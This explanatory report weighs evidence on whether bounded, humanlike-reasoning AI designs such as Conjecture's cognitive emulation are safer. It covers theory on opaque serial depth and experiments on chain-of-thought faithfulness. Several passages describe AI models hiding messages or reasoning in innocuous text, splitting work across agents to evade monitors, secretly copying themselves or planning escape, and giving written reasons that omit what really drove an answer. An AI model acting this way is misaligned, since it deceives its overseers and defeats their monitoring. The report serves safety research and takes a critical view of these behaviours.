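# What evidence would show that bounded, humanlike-reasoning AI designs are actually safer

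## The designs and the safety claims made for them

Several researchers have proposed building capable AI out of reasoning steps that a person can read, instead of training one large network whose methods nobody wrote or fully understands. The best-known version is cognitive emulation, or CoEm, from Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the company in March 2022, according to Conjecture's *Our Story*. Conjecture aims to build a bounded system, meaning one whose abilities the builders can predict and keep within a known range, here roughly the human range. The proposers say such systems would be safer than the language models now in wide use. Nobody appears to have published safety results for a complete system of this kind, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary models and partial prototypes.

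### How an ordinary language model gets its abilities

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights, arranged in layers. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training begins with random weights. The software feeds in real text and computes an error, normally −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The error is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The software then uses calculus to find which way a small change to each weight would lower the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

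Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as maths or programming problems, a grader scores the results, and the software adjusts the weights to make whatever the model produced in a high-scoring attempt more likely.

End-to-end optimisation means training one large network on results alone, so that it develops its internal methods during training. No engineer writes down how to do long division or plan a piece of software. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) describe such systems as more "grown" than "written".

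Current models often write a chain of thought, which is text they produce while working towards an answer. The model produces one token, the software adds it to the input, and the network runs again on the longer text. A sum worked out in line three is therefore available in line ten. The calculation that produces each token, however, passes through the network's layers as arrays of numbers. Hidden computation is reasoning within these layers that affects the result but doesn't appear in the text.

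Safety researchers worry about opacity because it leaves them with little except testing. Leahy and Alfour compare this to a former Oracle employee's story about the company's database, whose millions of lines of tangled code go through days of automated tests after every change. Oracle's programmers can at least test one part of the code by itself, but Leahy and Alfour argue that developers cannot isolate the parts of a neural network in this way, and that fixing one failure often causes others that nobody predicted. A model may pass every test and still have an ability that none of the tests covered. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, many of whose abilities were discovered long after release. Those late discoveries did little harm, but researchers fear that a later system will cross from harmless to dangerous abilities before anyone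 notices.

### Cognitive emulation in its own terms

Conjecture published the proposal in February 2023 and called it "naive" in the subtitle. The proposal is short, and the company withheld most technical details because other developers were racing to build more powerful systems. Its goal was "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". An artificial general intelligence (AGI) has the full breadth of human abilities, and an aligned one would want what people want. Conjecture wanted to build something easier, a system whose limits its builders would know even if it lacked good values.

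A cognitive emulation (CoEm) copies the logical steps of human reasoning, whereas the "ems" described by the economist Robin Hanson simulate particular human brains. Either a neural network or ordinary code can carry out a given step, as long as the outputs match what a human mind would logically produce and nothing unaccounted for goes on underneath. Conjecture compares this with Rust, a programming language that rules out certain dangerous memory operations unless the programmer marks a section of code as "unsafe", so that anyone looking for the risky parts knows where to find them. An em remains a black box, so people who trust it are trusting the copying process, but they are supposed to be able to check a CoEm itself.

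Conjecture calls computation that works without anyone knowing why "Magic", and proposes using as little of it as possible and recording where it is used. Most of modern machine learning counts as Magic, and Conjecture concedes that a good deal of human intuition does too. That concession matters more than it may seem to, because a strong chess player often sees a good move before being able to say what is good about it. An emulation of that player needs some way to find such moves without explicit reasons, and the obvious candidate is a trained network.

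Conjecture uses chess to illustrate its goal, a machine that plays well "for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It also uses chess to explain why its path is slower. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, is both simpler and far stronger than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that took engineers a great deal of bespoke work. But Deep Blue is an awkward model for a CoEm, because it examined around 200 million positions a second, which is nothing like how a person plays. A system that people wrote line by line may still not reason in a humanlike way.

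The safety case centres on bounding a system's abilities. Developers can forecast fairly well how a network's average error will fall as they add data and computing power, but not which abilities will appear. Conjecture hopes that builders who understand a system's parts can predict the abilities of the whole and keep them within the human range. *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal* raises a doubt about this. Neuroscientists who fully understood a two-year-old's brain could say what the child can do now, but not necessarily what the same brain will do at thirty. The same difficulty arises with a system that learns, or that gets more time and better tools, even if people can read its present steps.

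Conjecture chose the human range because laws, contracts and workplace rules are written on the assumption that nobody involved is vastly more capable than a person. It argues that societies have long experience of how people go wrong, not that people are inherently well behaved. How good a standard this makes is a separate question, which psychologists have studied. Conjecture's test is that in any scheme involving humans, one should be able to replace the humans with CoEms "without breaking or drastically altering their behavior". A team whose system fails the test has built a slightly more sophisticated unaligned AGI. One reader of the questions post asked whether a system that writes long texts in seconds, day and night, is still within human range even if each text is of human quality. The proposal sets no limit on speed or on the number of copies, though a bank would surely behave differently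 if it replaced one clerk with ten thousand that never tired.

Conjecture also wants the systems to be redirectable, as people roughly are. Employees do many kinds of work for pay, and speedrunners work hard to finish a video game a second faster. The company expects to keep this flexibility while leaving out most emotions, values and desires. The three readers doubted that people are so easy to redirect. Pay and threats change what a person does more readily than what the person wants, and it is hard to change the goals of a neighbour who is equally clever and powerful. The plan is also in some tension with the swap test, since a clerk's honesty presumably depends partly on the emotions and values that the design omits.

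On misuse the proposal is blunt: a malicious or careless user could still do enormous damage with CoEm. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), published that July, turns this into part of the pitch and says the approach moves the world from a risk of misaligned systems to a risk of misused ones. The same introduction lists what the company would avoid:

- ever larger models
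- autonomous agents or swarms of them
- big black boxes
- training a whole pattern of behaviour end to end

It instead describes libraries of human-level "macros" with a person in the loop. Its language is stronger than February's, with "guarantees about what the system will do" replacing the hope of predicting capabilities.

### The roadmap and what came of it

The claims were stronger still by February 2024, when *2 Years* (Leahy, 2024) described systems that combine language models with ordinary software, carry out basic steps "with perfect accuracy", and chain them into larger tasks. Accuracy matters here because errors compound over a chain. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. But Leahy did not list the steps or give any measurements or error rates.

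The December 2024 roadmap is more guarded, and calls itself a sketch. It has five phases:

1. Infrastructure. This is Tactics, a hosted platform where a developer can call a language model in a single line of code and get a working web service.
2. A programming language, CTAC, about halfway between code and prompts. One inspiration is Ltac, a language for steering the proof assistant Coq, in which the keyword "try" attempts a step and restores the earlier state if the step fails. Leahy and Alfour imagine similar keywords for AI, such as "reflect", with which a system would look over the record of what it had just done.
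3. Horizontal scaling, or covering more tasks without making the underlying model more powerful.
4. Vertical scaling, or handling harder tasks. Developers would teach a model chosen pieces of knowledge, check how each one generalised, and undo the lesson if something unwanted came with it. The extreme case is an "empty language model", trained on patterns but no facts, which Conjecture said it could not afford to build.
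5. Cognitive emulation proper, meaning programs that solve problems the way people do. One milestone would be to distil mathematicians' proof techniques, which mostly spread by word of mouth, into reusable software.

Phase 3 has the most concrete illustration, Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short JavaScript programs, storing them as "skills" and reusing them in later programs. Leahy and Alfour like this arrangement because the model acts on the game only through code, which a person can review before it runs, pause while it runs, or study afterwards from the record. But when they looked at the skills from one run, they found clumsy ones such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2.js" alongside sensible ones such as "craftChest.js". A person could read any one of the files, but the library as a whole was turning into a mess. Leahy and Alfour treat this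 as the main problem of the phase, because readable parts do not automatically make a readable system.

The first three phases run on existing language models that other developers trained end to end. They make the connections between model calls readable but leave the inside of each call unchanged. Only phase 4 would let builders know what a component had learned, and the roadmap describes that research as "highly speculative at this time". Leahy told a reader that he was most confident in phases 1 to 3, which means he was less confident in phase 4, the phase that the claim to bound the components most depends on.

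In the same exchange, Leahy gave perhaps the clearest statement of the safety logic. CoEm was meant to avoid problems such as an AI's goals shifting as it reflects on them, not to solve them. Developers would stay outside the range of abilities where these problems become serious, and if they could not be sure how a system would behave, they could decline to build it. When the reader objected that developers often give up legibility to gain capability, Leahy answered that this choice was political, not technical. Much of the safety argument then falls outside engineering, because the design is safe only as long as someone keeps its builders and their competitors from abandoning it.

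Conjecture released mostly tooling. *Building an Infinite Craft Clone with Tactics*, written while the platform was still in alpha testing, walks through a small word-combining game. The roadmap called CTAC an early proof of concept. The company's undated *Product* page describes Tactics as "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" and advertises for partners. The roadmap is the newest article listed on the company's website. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI.

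None of these releases includes a test of whether a CoEm stays within a predicted range. The questions from 2023 also seem to have gone unanswered. Conjecture promised a follow-up within weeks, and a later comment asking whether it was still coming has no reply. One commenter on the copy of the proposal, *Cognitive Emulation*, posted to the forum LessWrong disliked it for giving too little detail to judge. The later documents add much more about software than about evidence. The company's closure means that the best-known attempt ended without a published result either way, though it does not refute the idea.

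### Three neighbouring proposals

Conjecture did not claim to have invented the ideas and named the nonprofit Ought among those with similar ones. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought set theirs out in April 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which places AI systems on a spectrum. At one end are systems that developers optimise end to end and reward for the final result (outcome supervision). At the other are systems built from task breakdowns that people understand, where supervision applies to the individual steps (process supervision). Engineers could expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work before launch because they understood its parts and its plan, rather than because they had launched many telescopes and kept the good ones. The argument is partly about usefulness, since training a system on the outcomes of thirty-year forecasts would mean waiting thirty years.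 Unlike CoEm, a process-based system need not stay within human ability or think as a person would, and its safety is supposed to come from what the developers reward.

Tamera Lanham's externalized reasoning oversight, from August 2022, changes much less. It keeps the language model, has it reason in natural language, and gives the transcript to an overseer who can reject an answer if the reasoning behind it looks deceptive or otherwise dangerous. This works only if the written reasoning really produces the answer, and Lanham discussed possible failures, including a model that hides messages in innocent-looking text. The scheme does not limit the model's ability. It is the closest of these proposals to the chain-of-thought monitoring AI companies now do.

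Eric Drexler's open agency model, published in 2023, is patterned on organisations rather than individual minds. Some models generate a range of plans, and others criticise and compare them. People choose a plan, and further models carry out pieces of it as bounded tasks with limited budgets and time, while others monitor the results. The individual models may be opaque, and may be better than any person at their particular jobs. For safety, Drexler relies on the separation of roles and on the plans and assessments passed between them. Much of his design would still work if the models' reasoning were unreadable, but Lanham's scheme would fail.

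### Six claims

"Safer" is too loose a word to test. The safety claim that these proposals share in part, and that CoEm makes in full, comes apart into six:

- The system is legible: a competent person can read and follow its steps. Reviewers who had no hand in building it would confirm this by predicting what steps will output and catching planted errors at a high, measured rate. They would refute it by approving steps that contain serious planted errors.
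- It is faithful, in that the readable steps reflect what actually produced the answer. Confirmation would come from experimenters editing a step and seeing the answer change as the edit implies, over many kinds of task. If answers survive the corruption of the reasoning they supposedly rest on, or depend on a hint that the reasoning never mentions, the claim fails.
- It is complete, with no hidden computation that matters. A measured ceiling on what any component can work out unseen, comfortably below anything dangerous, would support this. A system that carried out a harmful plan whose essential reasoning appeared in none of its steps would refute it.
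- It is bounded. The convincing evidence would be a forecast of its abilities, published in advance, that held up when independent testers tried hard to push the system past it. One important ability outside the forecast would count heavily against the claim, above all if it appeared when someone merely added tools, copies or running time.
- It is humanlike in its failures. Support would consist of errors that fall on the same problems as people's errors and take similar forms, on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. Frequent mistakes that no competent person would make, on tasks that people find easy, would refute it.
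- It is useful enough for people to adopt. Organisations would confirm this by choosing such systems for real work at their actual price. A lasting gap in quality, cost or speed that led builders to strip out the readable steps would refute it.

The claims depend on one another. A legible account of a system's reasoning misleads its reader if it is not faithful, and a faithful account that leaves out half the reasoning cannot support a forecast of what the system will do. Usefulness also matters for safety, because a safe design prevents accidents only if people use it. Lanham's proposal needs the first three claims but does not need bounds or humanlike failures. Ought's emphasizes readable steps and usefulness. Drexler's relies on bounded tasks and requires little of each model's internal workings. Evidence against humanlike failures would therefore weaken the safety case for CoEm and leave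 the case for the other designs largely unaffected.

### Ordinary models as stand-ins

An ordinary language model that writes a chain of thought is only a proxy for these designs. Lanham's scheme comes closest to it, since it starts with such a model, but it adds the overseer and needs the written reasoning to be genuine. Nobody designed the steps in the ordinary model's text. Training made that text likely because it helped with prediction or with scores, and nothing in the architecture forces the decisive reasoning to pass through it. The model also has no built-in limit at human ability. A good result for such a model therefore does not establish that a CoEm would be safe, nor does a bad result automatically count against one.

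The results are still relevant to the designs, mainly because the designs contain the same models. Conjecture's and Ought's programs both call these models, and each call can hide computation. If a model can, without writing anything, solve a problem that takes a person ten minutes, then a single "readable step" that calls this model can hide the equivalent of about ten minutes of human reasoning. Measurements of what models can solve without writing therefore apply almost directly to the designs.

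Experiments on the faithfulness of chains of thought carry over less directly to systems built from separate steps. A model writing a chain of thought can ignore its earlier text because it also has the original question. In these systems, the builder can give a component only the previous step's output, so the component has to work from it. This removes one way for written reasoning to have no effect on the answer. The component could still give a false account of how it reached its output, or put information into its wording that a human reader would not notice.

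Findings about training apply to these designs if developers reward only the final results of the assembled system and let that reward reshape the models inside it. Training then puts the same pressure on those models as on an ordinary model, and the readable steps can stop matching the system's actual reasoning. CoEm and Ought's design both forbid this kind of training. How much the training experiments count against them depends on whether developers would keep to the rule once breaking it made their product better.

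## What theory says about confining reasoning to visible steps

Nearly all the designs described so far use language models for some of their steps, and each call to a model can hide computation. Computer scientists have proved limits on one kind of hidden computation, serial work, in which each step needs the result of the step before. These limits are the strongest theoretical support for the claim that a design can be complete, meaning that it has no hidden computation that matters.

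### Why long computations have to pass through text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process their input tokens in parallel, one layer at a time. Each layer updates the numbers representing each token, using what the layer below computed for that token and earlier ones. Results can pass to higher layers and later tokens, but never back to lower layers. Layer 3 can use a result from layer 80 only after the model has written it as a token and read that token as new input.

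Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and describes a long series of swaps. A person follows the ball one swap at a time. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it has to answer at once and there are enough swaps, it has too few layers to follow the ball. If it writes down the ball's position after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how far such writing extends a transformer's reach. The answer depends on how many tokens it writes for an input of *n* tokens:

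| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a small class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. The cup problem lies outside it. |
| About log *n* | Little more, if anything. It still cannot tell in general whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another. |
| About *n* | Any problem that needs only a fixed set of states, updated symbol by symbol, such as the cups. |
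| Any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, a class called P. |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log *n* is about 10 and *n*² is a million.

These results depend on several assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The proofs of what a transformer cannot do depend on conjectures that most specialists believe but nobody had proved when they wrote, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than the class containing the cup problem. The proofs of what it can do assume a slightly idealised network. The theorems also concern solving a problem perfectly at every input length with the best possible weights, whereas a real model has the weights it got from training and makes mistakes.

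*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real models by proving limits on average accuracy for any transformer, regardless of how it was trained. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. If an experimenter replaces a model's chain of thought with something that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler tokens, the model cannot score above the ceiling.

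They tested this with a puzzle about an object with 60 possible orientations. The input lists rotations in order, and the model has to name the final orientation. A guess is right 1.7% of the time, and theory predicts that no fixed-depth circuit does better on long inputs. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation solved the puzzle perfectly for up to 128 rotations. They scored between 1.5% and 1.9% when filler replaced the written orientations. Models that wrote down only some of the orientations did no better than guessing.

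He and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. These models scored 71% to 80% with their text and at chance without it. Outcome training can change what a model writes, but it cannot remove the model's need to write when a serial task is long enough. This helps anyone who wants to read the reasoning of systems built from transformers, including CoEm prototypes.

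The last row of the table is less favorable to Conjecture's case. A transformer allowed to write enough text can in principle solve anything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which goes far beyond what an unaided person can do. Making a system reason in text therefore limits what it can do unseen, but does not keep its abilities within the human range. The claim that its abilities are bounded needs some other support, such as a cap on how much the system may write.

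### How much fits into a single pass

All of this applies to long computations, but a modern network can do a lot in a short one. In the cup problem, it can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so 512 swaps take nine rounds instead of 512.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that for problems of this sort, the length of input a transformer can handle without writing out intermediate steps grows exponentially with its number of layers. They calculate that 32 layers are enough for sequences of up to 107 symbols, and for telling whether two points are connected in a network of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the figures rise to 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points.

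Those figures show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In He and colleagues' rotation puzzle, networks without a chain of thought tracked about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. On another of their tasks, a fixed-depth circuit could in theory score 100%, but the trained networks reached only 25%. Researchers therefore have to measure what a given model can do without a chain of thought, and they have done so by how long a person would need for the same tasks.

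The theorems put no comparable limit on parallel work. A model can compare a thousand options in one pass, as long as no comparison depends on the result of another.

### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to compare designs, because engineers don't agree on what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a more exact measure. Opaque serial depth is the longest run of consecutive computation that a system can do without passing through readable text.

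*An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns this into a rule that companies could apply. Redwood imagines rebuilding the whole system as a circuit of up to 10²⁶ simple gates, each of which takes two 32-bit values and outputs one. If every path longer than *D* gates passes through a readable point, the system's depth is at most *D*. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair.

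Redwood also defines a readable point. The model must have learned what to output there from human material, and its developers must not have added new symbols or turned the old ones into a code for its internal numbers. Training must not send corrections backwards through the point, since that would tune the tokens to be most useful to the next part of the network, whether or not a person could understand them.

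If a model with 100 layers must write a token after each pass, its longest run of hidden computation is about 100 layer-steps. That run grows to about 100,000 layer-steps if the same network feeds its final internal vector straight back into its first layer for 1,000 passes before writing anything, as in a scaled-up version of Coconut, a design from Meta.

The first model can also do 100,000 layer-steps of serial work by writing 1,000 tokens, but it gives an overseer a token to read after every 100 layer-steps. Each token also carries little information. Picking one from a vocabulary of 262,144 conveys at most 18 bits, while a vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers holds 131,072 bits.

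In gates, Redwood's rough formula for a standard transformer is

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ *h* + log₂ *n* + 17),

where *h* is the number of values the network holds for each token and *n* is the length of the text. With 100 layers, *h* = 8,192 and *n* = 131,072, each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 gates. The writing model has a depth of about 8,600, and the one that carries vectors through 1,000 passes has a depth of about 8.6 million. Redwood found no open chain-of-thought model deeper than 17,000, and estimates that depth grows by about 22% a year on current trends. A thousandfold jump would be worth more than 30 years of that growth.

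Developers can calculate such a bound before training because it depends on how the network's parts connect, which training doesn't change. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a program that does this in seconds from a description of the network. For the models they checked, its results were about 28% above their hand calculations. The bounds are most useful for comparing models under one set of rules, because the same model can get very different bounds under different rules. For Google's Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490, while Redwood got 1,954 using more permissive gates.

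The calculation has to cover the system as its developers will run it. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes how the calculation could go wrong for Huginn, a model that sends each token through some of the same layers several times. If Huginn makes at most ten passes per token but has only five memory slots for the results, the sixth pass overwrites the result of the first. The first pass on the next token can then use a result that has already been through six passes, and the token after that can build on it again. The chain of hidden computation therefore grows with the length of the text, even though each token stays within its limit of ten passes.

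Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks companies to publish how they would identify designs that allow much more hidden reasoning, with opaque serial depth as the baseline. It also asks what evidence would convince them that such a design was still easy enough to monitor.

A bound on depth doesn't show what computation happens within it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high on Redwood's depth measure mainly because it repeatedly applies a simple rescaling to 16 numbers, which could hardly hide a plot. Redwood regards this as a flaw in the measure. More worryingly, the measured depth stays the same if reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish. Redwood designed the measure this way because it wanted a number that companies could settle in advance. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the computational depth of its frontier models,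 including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Yet Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of OpenAI's earlier models, for reasons that Redwood calls unclear.

### From safe parts to a safe whole

If a system's components exchange only ordinary text and keep only text as memory, the depth of the whole system is no greater than that of its deepest single pass. This holds for any number of components, so the bound on the models inside a CoEm or one of Ought's systems could also apply to the whole system. However, Redwood doesn't count computation on computers that a model uses as tools. A model could write a short program that runs for a billion steps, and although a person could read the program, none of those steps would count toward the system's depth.

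Other desirable properties carry over less easily from the parts to the whole. One reader of Conjecture's proposal pointed out that a system of many components isn't automatically interpretable, robust or easy to redirect. Its builders have to demonstrate each property for their particular design. The reader added that producing plans doesn't make a system interpretable either, and directed this point at Drexler's model too. Voyager's skill library, which mixes tidy and untidy skills, is a mild example of the problem.

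Safety can fail in the same way. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models a system as a set of abilities plus rules for what they make possible together. For example, one component might be able to read patients' records but not contact anyone, while another can send email but not see the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can. Spera's proof reduces this case to two harmless abilities and one rule that combines them into a forbidden one. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security engineers have studied such combinations for decades. Combining abilities does seem to be common in ordinary work, since 42.6% of the traces Spera examined, from public tests of AI systems using several tools, included a step that needed two or more abilities at once.

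A stricter test for each component would not solve this, according to *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026). For example, with two locked files and their two keys, file 1 with key 2 is harmless, and so is file 2 with key 1. A test that approves every harmless combination must therefore pass all four items, but this also approves the harmful combination of file 1 with key 1, which opens the file. No way of sorting the items individually into safe and unsafe gets every combination right. The paper also describes a problem for monitors. If one agent does the first half of a dangerous computation and another does the second, a monitor attached to either agent observes only half.

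Safety engineers reached a similar view by studying accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that safety is a property of a technical system together with the organisation and economy around it, and that claims about a component mean little unless they specify the context in which it is used.

Conjecture's best reply is that a CoEm's builders would know where to look for hidden reasoning, because they would have marked every part that works for unknown reasons. The company also planned to use language models "sparingly" and to train them for specific, predictable tasks. A depth bound would suit this plan, because the builders could label each marked part with how much serial work it can do out of view.

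Spera's framework also offers the proponents some support. If the builders can list every ability and every rule for combining them, a fast program can work out every ability the system could reach. It starts with the abilities the system has, adds whatever those make possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. Builders of a system with explicit components can at least start the list from those components, while it is hard to see where builders of one large network would start.

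Theory also gives designers a reason to break work into small steps. He et al. argue that a checker that reads a chain in one pass can check it only if each step follows by a short computation from the input and a few earlier steps. If a step skips a long serial calculation, the checker would have to redo it. Small steps bring a separate problem, however, because errors accumulate.

The strength of the reply depends on the list of abilities. A reviewer who sees a language model call marked as uninterpreted knows where the unknown part is but not what it can do, which was the problem with GPT-3. Tracking probably helps a good deal in a system with three marked parts, each trained for one narrow job. If nearly every step calls a general-purpose model, as in the early phases of Leahy and Alfour's roadmap, nearly every step is marked and the reviewer learns little from the marks.

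### Many fast copies

The same problem arises when the parts are all alike. Suppose a builder makes a system with the abilities of one competent person. A commenter on Conjecture's proposal argued that running one copy at human speed achieves little, since one could hire a person instead. Running a thousand copies at a thousand times human speed would amount to a completely different AI system, and the builder would then need a way to make that whole system safe. Another reader imagined a "civilization" of such minds with thousands of years to plan an escape.

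A thousand copies at that speed would do a million person-years of work each calendar year. Extra copies help with work that splits into independent pieces, but they can't shorten a calculation in which each step depends on the one before. Extra speed helps with both. One fast copy could do 30 years of human work in 11 days, before most institutions had reacted to anything it did.

The objection is especially strong against the swap test. The laws and workplaces that Conjecture wants to rely on are also designed for people who work at human speed and take about 20 years to raise. Even groups of ordinary people are difficult to control. One commenter doubted that anyone knows how to build a corporation whose leaders reliably behave well.

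The obvious answer is to make speed and the number of copies part of the bound. The commenter who raised the thousand copies had heard the idea from someone at Conjecture, who described a system that would be "safe to run at a human speed". Such a limit is easy to state and check, since the operator can count processes and set a clock. But it gives up much of the economic reason for using software, and a competitor or a thief could remove it without changing the design. Another commenter stressed that operators could wipe copies, restore them to an earlier state and run them through thousands of test scenarios. That would help operators learn how one copy behaves, but it would help less with a population whose members react to each other.

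Adding more copies doesn't increase opaque serial depth as long as they communicate in text, but it does increase the amount of text. No human staff could read the notes from a million person-years of work, so other AI systems would have to do most of the reading. If the copies exchanged internal vectors instead, relying on AI readers would fail too. For this case, Redwood suggests also tracking the total computation in any group of models that interact without readable text between them. It warns that once developers have models that reason at length in internal vectors, connecting those models through such vectors may be very easy.

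### What a depth limit leaves open

Redwood argues that depth matters because the most alarming things an AI system might do, such as secretly setting up an unauthorised copy of itself inside a company, seem to need a long process of forming and revising a plan. A system with low depth would have to put much of that process into text. This argument is plausible, and it is the theory's main contribution to safety. It doesn't cover harms that need little planning, which Redwood acknowledges exist.

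It also assumes that the text means what it appears to mean. He and colleagues state that none of their theorems requires a chain of thought to be faithful or readable. A model solving the rotation puzzle has to record the orientations, but it could do so in a private code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that transformers can in principle hide computation in ordinary-looking text without detection, and they expect training a model to do so would eventually succeed.

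A model's visible reasoning can be unfaithful even when it contains no coded messages, because the real reason for a decision often takes few serial steps to compute. A model screening job applicants could mark someone down for a foreign-sounding name within a single pass and then write two pages of sensible remarks about experience, all without exceeding the depth limit. Only experiments on the model's behaviour can show whether its stated reasons are the real ones.

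The theory is even less informative about a system's aims. Two models with the same connections but different weights have the same depth bound, even if one is honest and the other has learned to deceive its users.

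## Experiments on whether written reasoning reflects what produced the answer

Researchers ask whether a chain of thought causes the answer, so that a different text would have led to a different answer, and whether it discloses everything that influenced the answer. Reports of their results often merge these two questions. Consider again the model that marks down a job applicant for a foreign-sounding name. If editing the two pages it writes about experience changes its verdict, the text is a cause of the verdict, but it doesn't disclose that the name shaped what the model wrote. A text can also show how the model could reach an answer without causing that answer, as when a model writes out correct working for a sum it had already solved. A claim that a design is faithful requires evidence of both causation and disclosure, and each needs its own kind of experiment.

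### Editing the text

The obvious way to test for causation is to tamper with the text and see what happens to the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this at the AI company Anthropic, a year after Tamera Lanham had proposed externalized reasoning oversight. They took a model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each. They then made four kinds of edit:

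- cutting the chain off after each sentence and asking for the answer at once
- having another model put a mistake into one sentence, then letting the first model carry on from there
- having another model reword the beginning, then letting the first model carry on
- replacing the whole chain with rows of dots

One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, the model clearly used the altered text. It went on to calculate 6%, found that this was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

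On other questions it hardly used the text. The two middle columns below show the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the experimenters cut the text or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without and with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| LogiQA (logic problems from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
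| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68%, 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

The model could answer 96% of the school science questions without writing anything, so its written reasoning contributed little to those answers. Logic problems were unusual because the written reasoning often changed the answer but almost never improved accuracy.

The other two edits tested whether the model used the text in hidden ways. Putting dots in place of the chain did not improve accuracy, so the model was not using the extra tokens for unwritten reasoning. Rewording the chain also made little difference, which is evidence against information hidden in the phrasing. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning in most of the tasks, presumably because they could do more without it.

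These tests can understate how much a model relies on its written reasoning. If the model corrects the planted mistake, it will give its original answer, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that it ignored the text. The tests also used older models, whereas current ones write far longer chains of reasoning and learn to do so through reinforcement learning. In a newer test of the same sort, He and colleagues found that filler text reduced accuracy on a rotation puzzle to chance, but they chose a task that the model couldn't do without the written reasoning.

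Builders of systems made from separate steps can make the answer depend on the written reasoning by restricting what each component receives. But a component's written reasoning may still omit the parts of its input that influenced its output.

### Planting a hint

To test whether written reasoning discloses an influence on a model's answer, an experimenter must know about the influence in advance, and usually plants it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method for chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. As *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, the feature changed the models' final answers but did not show up in any of the chains. The written reasoning therefore could not fully account for how the models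 reached their answers.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models six kinds of hint and measured how often the written reasoning mentioned using the hint, counting only questions on which it changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the rates as 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a thorough-looking explanation isn't evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

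Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, asking each model 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of the hinted runs. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was 53.9% when the hint was a user's suggested answer.

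In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. An overseer who read only the final answers would therefore miss most of these acknowledgements.

None of these percentages is very reliable. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, the methods agreed barely more than chance would predict. Deciding whether a passing remark about the user's opinion counts as admitting that the model followed it is often a matter of judgement.

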